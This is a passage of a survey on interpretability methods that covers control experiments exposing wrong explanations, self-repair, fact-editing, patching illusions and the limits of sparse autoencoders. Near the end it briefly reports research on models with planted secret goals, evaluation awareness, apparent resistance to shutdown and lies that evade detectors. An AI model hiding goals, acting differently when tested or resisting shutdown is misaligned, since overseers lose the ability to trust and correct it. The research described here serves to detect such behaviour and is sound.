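Budding and Zednik make a more concrete proposal. They want models of a system's inner processes that reproduce its behaviour and also match its causal structure. They and Williams and colleagues point to causal abstraction, which checks a high-level description against a network's internals. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. She finds the activations that seem to hold this subtotal, records them while the network works on 2 + 3 + 4, and inserts them into its run on 6 + 1 + 1. If she is right, the network should now answer 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 8. This test combines a high-level hypothesis,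 a low-level intervention and a behavioural result. However, it covers only the inputs she tries, so if she uses only small numbers, she won't discover whether the network switches to a different method for totals above 100.

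## Control experiments that exposed wrong explanations of single parts

An explanation of a neuron or a circuit can fit everything a researcher has seen and still be wrong. Researchers usually check for this with control experiments, in which they repeat the analysis under conditions where they know roughly what it should find. For example, if a method still produces an explanation after everything the network learned has been erased, that explanation can't be about what the network learned. Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2024 and tested older methods and models, but newer methods can go wrong in the same ways.

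### A chip that people already understand

Neuroscientists have trouble checking their methods because nobody knows the right answers about the brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested some of these methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal.

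"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Only one or two of the games needed the remaining 385 or so. Some of these mattered to only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a transistor's function was specific to Donkey Kong.

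No transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games tested that needs a certain operation, removing a transistor involved in it will stop only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need it too. The ablation results correctly showed which transistors a game needs, but it would be a mistake to conclude that those transistors are for that game. Jonas and Kording thought the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation, since a game uses so many operations at once.

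The chip experiment shows that ablation on a handful of tasks can't distinguish a specialised part from a general one, which is a reason to test any supposedly specialised part on many more tasks. Trained networks may still have more specialised parts than the chip, whose designers deliberately gave it general-purpose ones.

### Different text and different formats

Researchers often label a neuron in a language model by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with 624,712 sentences from four collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. In its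 top sentences from novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for single units, compared with 14 percent of the random sets, so the annotators were not just imagining them. But each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections, and patterns were about as common for random directions as for single units, appearing in 82 percent of their sets.

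Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be close together and resemble one another. The four collections occupy different regions of activation space, so each has different sentences at its edge. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy have a lot in common, as do the northernmost towns in Australia, but neither group shows what "north" means.

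Some meanings did carry over. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation for 27 percent of unit-word pairs. Only about 6 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, though that is about twice the share expected if the two collections were unrelated.

The "neurons" in this study were also the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer outputs for a marker at the start of each sentence, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. This makes them more like axes of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect single axes to have meanings. The study therefore gives strong reason not to rely on top examples from one dataset, but it is weaker evidence about feed-forward neurons, which several groups reassessed in 2026.

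Explanations of circuits can also depend on the format of a task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. The researchers found a small set of MLP layers and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that produce the letter. On ordinary questions, they could greatly simplify the information the heads use without losing performance, and what remained seemed partly to represent an option's place in the list, such as "third item".

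If the heads used only an option's position, it shouldn't matter which letters label the options. But when the researchers randomised the letters to test their own explanation, which would otherwise have looked complete, they found that it covered only part of what the heads did.

### Networks with nothing to find

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier's answer. In 2018 many methods for making these maps were in use, and people often judged them by whether the maps looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The new network memorised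 more than 95 percent of the labels but did no better than chance on new pictures, so it had learned nothing about what makes a picture a 3 or a shoe.

Maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. Maps based on the plain gradient did change, as they should. The gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the answer. Two other methods gave mixed results. A bird's outline was still visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several groups of layers, but whether a pixel counted for or against the answer was no longer related to the original map. One of the two methods multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. A black background has the value zero, so it stays blank whatever the network has learned, and a white digit on it still stands out. An edge detector, which uses no information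 about the network, produced similar pictures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies this result, arguing that the outcome of these tests depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both outline it because there is nothing else to outline, so a control experiment can mislead when the task is too easy. The researchers made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed, because it picked out the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

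*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The scientists had tested so many spots that some were bound to pass by chance. With the usual 5 percent threshold, testing 1,000 unrelated spots would produce about 50 false positives.

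The proposed remedy for networks is to apply a method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights. With 100 copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / 101

If the trained network beats all 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine copies match it, p is 10/101, or about 0.1, and the result could easily be an accident. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if the trained network beats them all. Several related tests don't require training a new network.

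The researchers compared probes on BERT with probes on random networks. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on random networks. In a third test, on a small model called Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Adding random layers on top of the embeddings reduced this to about 38 percent, and by the final layers the trained model did clearly better than that.

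A probe can read sentiment from a random network because the network still gives different words different numbers, and the probe can learn which numbers go with "awful". A probe's success is therefore not evidence that the network computed the sentiment, since the probe may have computed it instead. The test doesn't show that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment. Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks can also find features that look interpretable.

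### Many circuits that fit

Testing a method on random networks can reveal that it finds something everywhere. A different problem arises when a network does carry out a task, but several incompatible explanations of how it does so pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

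They first ran every circuit in this network on its own, with everything else removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Then they asked what logical operation each neuron in a circuit might perform. XOR can be computed through different intermediate steps, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". On average, about 536 interpretations fitted the activations in each circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

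The researchers also tried the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. They tested the matches by inserting activations from one run into another, as in the causal abstraction experiments in the previous section. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in total, so even this stricter kind of test didn't single out one explanation.

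The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations, presumably because the neurons had less freedom. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

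These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an explanation doesn't have to get much right. Two explanations also counted as different if they placed the same algorithm in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from toy networks may not carry over to large ones, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also note that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. That is true as long as the explanations agree on the inputs she cares about, including untested ones.

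Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. With B switched off, the network still works through A, so A looks like the whole circuit. With A switched off, B looks like the whole circuit. Both explanations account for the network's output perfectly, and they are equally simple.

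To refute the explanations that involve only one unit, a researcher can set the input to 0 and force A to 1. The network outputs 1, but someone who thought that B alone determined the output would have predicted 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that involves only A, so only the one with both units remains. This is easy with two units, but in a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which intervention would distinguish the candidate explanations.

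### Self-repair

Backups like A and B also occur in real language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the score of the model's answer, and how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

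After the researchers ablated an attention layer, the rest of the network partly made up for the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. If a layer normally adds 2 points, ablating it would then lower the answer's score by only 0.6 points, and a researcher who relied on ablation alone would greatly underestimate the layer's contribution.

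The developers of the 7-billion-parameter model did not use dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them. Dropout therefore could not explain the model's backups, though Kevin Wang and colleagues had suspected it in 2022 when they found backup heads in the small GPT-2. McGrath's group speculated that training might occasionally break parts of a network even without dropout, which would reward having backups, but they did not test this.

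Layers can also counteract one another without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. If the two contributions are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. For unrelated vectors with 4,096 numbers, even a similarity of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from the expected value of zero.

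The effect was missing early in training and grew later. It was more common for numbers, dates and punctuation than for words like "sustainability". When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They think that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. This interpretation goes beyond the measurements, but even without it, a feature found in one layer's output may be partly gone one layer later. The effect doesn't occur in GPT-2, so the many studies of that model didn't reveal it.

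### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method that replaces a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer, on the reasoning that a fact should be changed where the model stores it. To choose the layer, they used causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which in one example reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92 percent to 0.1 percent. Then they restored the original activations at one place at a time to see where this made "Seattle" likely again. On average, restoring activations in early to middle layers had the largest effect, and editing those layers worked.

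Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit individual facts. If it does, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. For 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, they ran causal tracing and also made edits with ROME at different layers. Tracing results and edit success had a slight negative correlation of −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice, and almost no correlation at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

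One weakness is that ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, where the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise. Tracing did predict success on that task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

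Causal tracing may still be right about where information passes through the model, but a successful edit there doesn't confirm it. Many studies had tested a claim about where a concept is located by changing the model at that place and checking whether its behaviour changed. Hase's group point out that this test means little unless someone also edits other places, because those edits may work too.

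### Interventions that create a new route

An intervention may also succeed by using a part of the network that is normally idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patching along a direction. In this technique, researchers measure one prompt's activations along a chosen direction, then set another prompt's activations to the same value along that direction without changing anything else. If the model then responds as though some property of the prompt had changed, they may conclude that the direction represents that property.

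The simplest example is a network that returns its input, a number x, unchanged. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with x but has a weight of 0, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

For the input 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and for the input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units equally. Only the first of these units differs between the runs, by 4, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the second run, so the direction seems to carry the input, though the network never uses it.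 The patch worked because it moved information from the first unit into the second, which can affect the output.

Makelov's group found the same thing in GPT-2. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang's group had already worked out much of how it does this. The model relies on a signal from certain attention heads about which name comes first, and the MLP layer after those heads seemed to play almost no part. Makelov's group used an automatic search to find two directions that would make the model choose the wrong name, one in that layer and one in the residual stream.

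| What they patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

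A reduction above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The "disconnected part" is the part of a direction that can't affect the output, like the first unit in the small network. An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect. Patching the whole layer did nothing to produce the wrong name, and the direction in that layer lost most of its effect without the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, so the technique can also give correct results.

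Makelov and his co-authors showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit. An edit could therefore work by activating a normally inactive pathway at a layer where the model never stored the fact, which may explain what Hase's group found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the automatic search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" because they see these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the right answer is plainly the third unit alone, which is the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part changes it to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation patching along this new direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

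That number depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1. With the vector rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the good direction passes, but so does the bad one, because both reduce to the same line when there is only one output. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this small network, though it can in GPT-2, which has 768 outputs per layer.

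Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. Wu and colleagues think the search found nothing, because it switched only 4.2 percent of answers, while the same search had reached about 85 percent in other work. They add that the measure in the table's middle column can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the model's preference for that name has halved, but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts often contribute to one signal, so a part that accounts for half of it matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu's group also criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, because it fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and never tested those directions on other pairs.

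The two sides have partly different goals. A direction that reliably changes a model's answers is useful for controlling the model, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. But researchers who want to explain how the model normally works have to rule out pathways it doesn't normally use, and patching the whole layer is an easy first check.

### Which control catches which mistake

| Mistake | Control |
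|---|---|
| Assuming that a part exists for the task that needs it | Ablate the part on many other tasks |
| Taking a pattern in one dataset or format for the part's meaning | Repeat the analysis on other text and in other formats |
| Using a method that finds explanations everywhere | Apply it to networks with random weights or shuffled labels |
| Accepting one of several explanations that fit | Intervene where the explanations predict different results |
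| Judging a part unimportant because ablation has little effect | Measure its direct contribution and what other parts do after the ablation |
| Assuming that a fact is stored wherever an edit works | Make the same edit in other places |
| Taking an idle route for the one the network uses | Patch the whole component, and remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output |

Most of these mistakes are just as possible in top-down work. Probes and steering are among its main tools, so the results on random networks and idle routes apply directly. A steering direction that makes a model more honest may act through a route that the model never uses when it is honest without steering. A direction derived from one set of examples may also represent the topic or style of those examples, much as unit 221 seemed to represent song titles.

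Purely behavioural studies avoid the problems of intervening inside a network, but their results can still have rival explanations. They also need a control equivalent to the random network. If a personality questionnaire gives a clear profile for a program that picks its answers at random, a clear profile for a language model means very little. Changing the wording or order of the options serves the same purpose as changing the sentences given to BERT, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

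## Learned features compared with simpler methods

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers who label neurons are labelling mixtures of features, so it makes sense to look for the features' directions instead. A probe can find a concept's direction only if someone has thought of the concept and collected labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so researchers hoped it would list a network's features, including ones nobody expected.

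For a while this hope dominated the field. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Christopher Potts (2026) writes in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a song about the dispute that followed, that people treated interpretability and sparse autoencoders as the same thing from then until March 2025. He thinks no record of successes justified this.

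### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a model's activations at one point, x, and tries to reproduce them from a small number of features. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

Each row of Wₑ belongs to one feature, and bₑ holds one constant per feature, so the calculation is the same as for a layer of neurons. There are far more features than numbers in x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the activations:

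x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the feature activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x through its many features, and researchers would learn nothing from them. The penalty makes training favour reconstructions in which most features are zero.

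Suppose that training has found the right directions for the three concepts from the first section, which are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that the encoder and decoder both use these directions and that the constants are zero. When only A is present, x is (1, 0), f is (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. When A and B are present together, x is (0.5, 0.87) and f is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right features are active, but the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half as long as it should be, and the squared error is about 0.25.

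The penalty also tends to make features slightly too weak, even in the easy case. With λ = 0.1, the exact reconstruction of A has a loss of 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. If the feature's activation were 0.95 instead of 1, the loss would be lower, at 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975. Newer designs avoid this weakening. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU autoencoders set activations below a learned threshold to zero and penalise the number of active features rather than the size of their activations.

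The features come without names, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions serves as an interpretability score. To steer with a feature, researchers set its activation to a chosen value and run the decoder. They often add back the original reconstruction error to preserve whatever the autoencoder missed.

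### What autoencoders miss or distort

Autoencoders miss a considerable amount of what is in a model's activations. When researchers replace the activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model gets worse at predicting text. In a LessWrong post, Lucius Bushnaq expressed this loss in terms of training compute. He guessed that most autoencoders leave a model about as good as one trained with a hundredth to a tenth of the compute, or less. The best case he knew of was OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, which reached a tenth of the compute.

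Papers often report "loss recovered" instead, which looks much better. In an example from a reply to Bushnaq, a model's loss (its average prediction error) is 2, rises to 3 with the reconstruction, and rises to 13 if researchers set all the activations at that point to zero. The autoencoder has then recovered (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 percent, of the loss. The percentage is high because zeroing the activations damages the model so badly, but going from 2 to 3 is still a serious drop in ability.

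Researchers choose the number of features, and this choice affects which features they find. A small autoencoder might have one feature for mathematical text where a larger one has separate features for algebra, geometry and statistics, which is called feature splitting. Neither list is plainly wrong, so it is hard to say which one the network itself uses. The sparsity penalty doesn't settle this because, as Potts points out, it is the same whether one feature represents a concept or several share it, as long as the activations add up to the same total.

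Feature absorption is a worse problem because it makes labels misleading. Suppose a network represents "city" and "Paris" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever a text mentions Paris. An autoencoder with these two features needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single feature that points halfway between them can reproduce it at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "Paris" feature that has absorbed part of "city". The "city" feature still activates for London and Cairo but not for Paris, and someone who reads the texts that activate it most would not notice that Paris is missing.

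Bushnaq doubts that a model must have a single correct list of features. He imagines a model with directions for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, where the dimensions represent attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits use the animal directions to look up facts about elephants, for example, while others use the attributes to infer that a furry animal may set off an allergy. The activations can be written as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding the two sums together would count everything twice. If the model is described in terms of animals, every attribute circuit has up to a thousand small connections. If it is described in terms of attributes, every animal circuit has fifty. Critics replied that the attributes are the real units and the animals are just common combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that describing the model in terms of attributes would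 still make the animal circuits unreadable.

### Whether the features belong to the network

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They took 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as seems to be true in real models. They trained four current autoencoder designs on these activations, with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four explained 71 percent of the variance in the activations, which would normally look like a respectable score. However, three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43 percent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

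TopK recovered 99.9 percent when all the features were equally common, so the task was possible. It may still be harder than the real one, since 20 active features in 100 dimensions is crowded and nobody knows how crowded a language model's activations are. High explained variance is also possible without such features. In a weekend experiment, StefanHex, a LessWrong user, clustered activations with a standard method and explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, about as much as basic autoencoders do. He didn't take this as evidence for or against autoencoders.

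A good interpretability score also doesn't guarantee that a feature reflects something the network learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Such features can come from the text alone, as with the probes that detected sentiment in random networks.

Korznikov's group randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to the random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2, a small open model Google released in 2024, the soft-frozen version performed almost as well as a normally trained autoencoder. It scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90, explained 79 percent of the variance against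 85 percent, and did as well or better in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

But "soft-frozen" directions can change more than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these features could still learn a great deal. Fully frozen directions are the better control, and they did clearly worse. They explained 58 percent of the variance and scored about 0.6 for editing, compared with about 0.73 after normal training. On one common test, however, they did as well as trained directions. When the team picked the single best feature for classifying texts by topic, sentiment or language, trained and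 fully frozen decoders both scored 0.70 at one of the sparsity levels. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

### Detecting a known concept

Even if an autoencoder's features are not the network's own, they might be good enough to use. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had released a large collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope, which Potts estimates cost $210,000 to $350,000 to train. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported trying to detect harmful requests with them. They had good reason to expect success. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations and can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this, and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

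The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The test prompts used jailbreaks and disguises that were missing from the training set.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on the single best feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear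 probe that used the autoencoder's full reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team correct the data used to train the linear probe. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team noticed this because one of the best autoencoder features was active on question marks, and they fixed the data before the final comparison. Without the fix, the linear probe would presumably have learned to look for questions too.

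A test on one concept is limited evidence, and harmful intent may be an awkward choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder probes on a wide range of datasets, under difficult conditions where they expected autoencoders to help. The probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, though Smith and colleagues note that this happened mainly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when data was scarce. Even occasional gains can help someone who tries every method and keeps the best, so Kantamneni's group compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with the same toolkit plus autoencoders. They found no consistent improvement.

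Kantamneni's group had wanted autoencoders to outperform simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being fooled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare with. Earlier successes may have the same weakness. The group list several, but each concerned a single example, and the comparisons varied in rigour. In one, ablating features was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns).

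### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on Gemma 2. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the existing labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary ones. The methods that need labelled data learned from these responses. The detection test also included misleading examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

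For steering, a judge model gave each response three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores a, b and c, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c). Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model steered toward baseball therefore scores zero if it writes fluently about baseball but ignores the instruction.

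Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for getting the model to express it, followed by finetuning (further training of the model on examples). One of the best methods for detecting a concept was also one of the simplest. It subtracts the average activations on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and uses the difference as a direction. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

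Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the problem was the features' labels rather than the features themselves. Instead of asking a language model to describe each feature, they took tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and checked which tags best matched the posts that activated the feature. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and layer, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several sites, the features now steered Gemma about as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still did better, but they call it a hard standard to meet because developers train models to follow prompts.

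This is good evidence that bad labels explain part of the poor result. But AxBench started from a concept and tested whether the autoencoder could steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started from thousands of features and kept those that matched a tag well. With their method, someone who needs a particular concept may find that no good feature exists for it. The method also requires labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

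### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Smith and colleagues announced that they would put aside fundamental work on autoencoders. They did not think their own result was enough to justify this on its own, but it was consistent with findings from Kantamneni's and Wu's groups and with failed attempts to make models forget specific knowledge. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where autoencoders outperform other methods.

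In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, which the team had come to see as far out of reach. Autoencoders still had large reconstruction errors, and self-repair made it hard to get clean results from ablation. The document also criticised the team for spending much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing what a lower but still substantial error would allow anyone to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that he learned little from the first half of that year.

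Under the new strategy, each project should have a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal for future ones. To prepare for models with hidden aims, for example, researchers can train a model to have a secret goal and see whether colleagues can discover it. Proxy tasks can be misleading, since a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still be useless against a model that lies more carefully. Researchers may also start from curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a test that would confirm the findings without relying on interpretability's own concepts. Correctly predicting how the model's behaviour will change is stronger evidence than finding a feature that seems to represent some concept.

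The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. They were impressed that a direction from a single pair of prompts reduced a Claude model's evaluation awareness, and that a model's chain of thought was enough to explain its apparent resistance to shutdown. They used to think that white-box methods, which use a model's internals, were inherently more rigorous than black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. They now think that either kind can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to falsify hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence. The controls in the previous section support this view.

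Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on evaluation awareness, has instead succeeded by exploring a question freely until it finds something interesting. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the exploration.

### Discovery and the case for full understanding

The comparisons above all involved concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. Nanda thinks autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when nobody knows what to look for. A team studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to indicate whether the model had information about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unknown names or claim ignorance about familiar ones. Autoencoders have also helped auditors find a hidden goal in a model.

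Such finds are real, but they don't show that an autoencoder was necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues used simple methods to find the same sort of accidental dataset patterns that autoencoders had revealed. Potts considers the promise of free discovery misleading because an autoencoder has a fixed number of features, and the model may still have a concept that isn't among them. In the artificial test by Korznikov's group, the rare features were the ones that went missing, which makes this more worrying because an auditor would often be looking for something rare.

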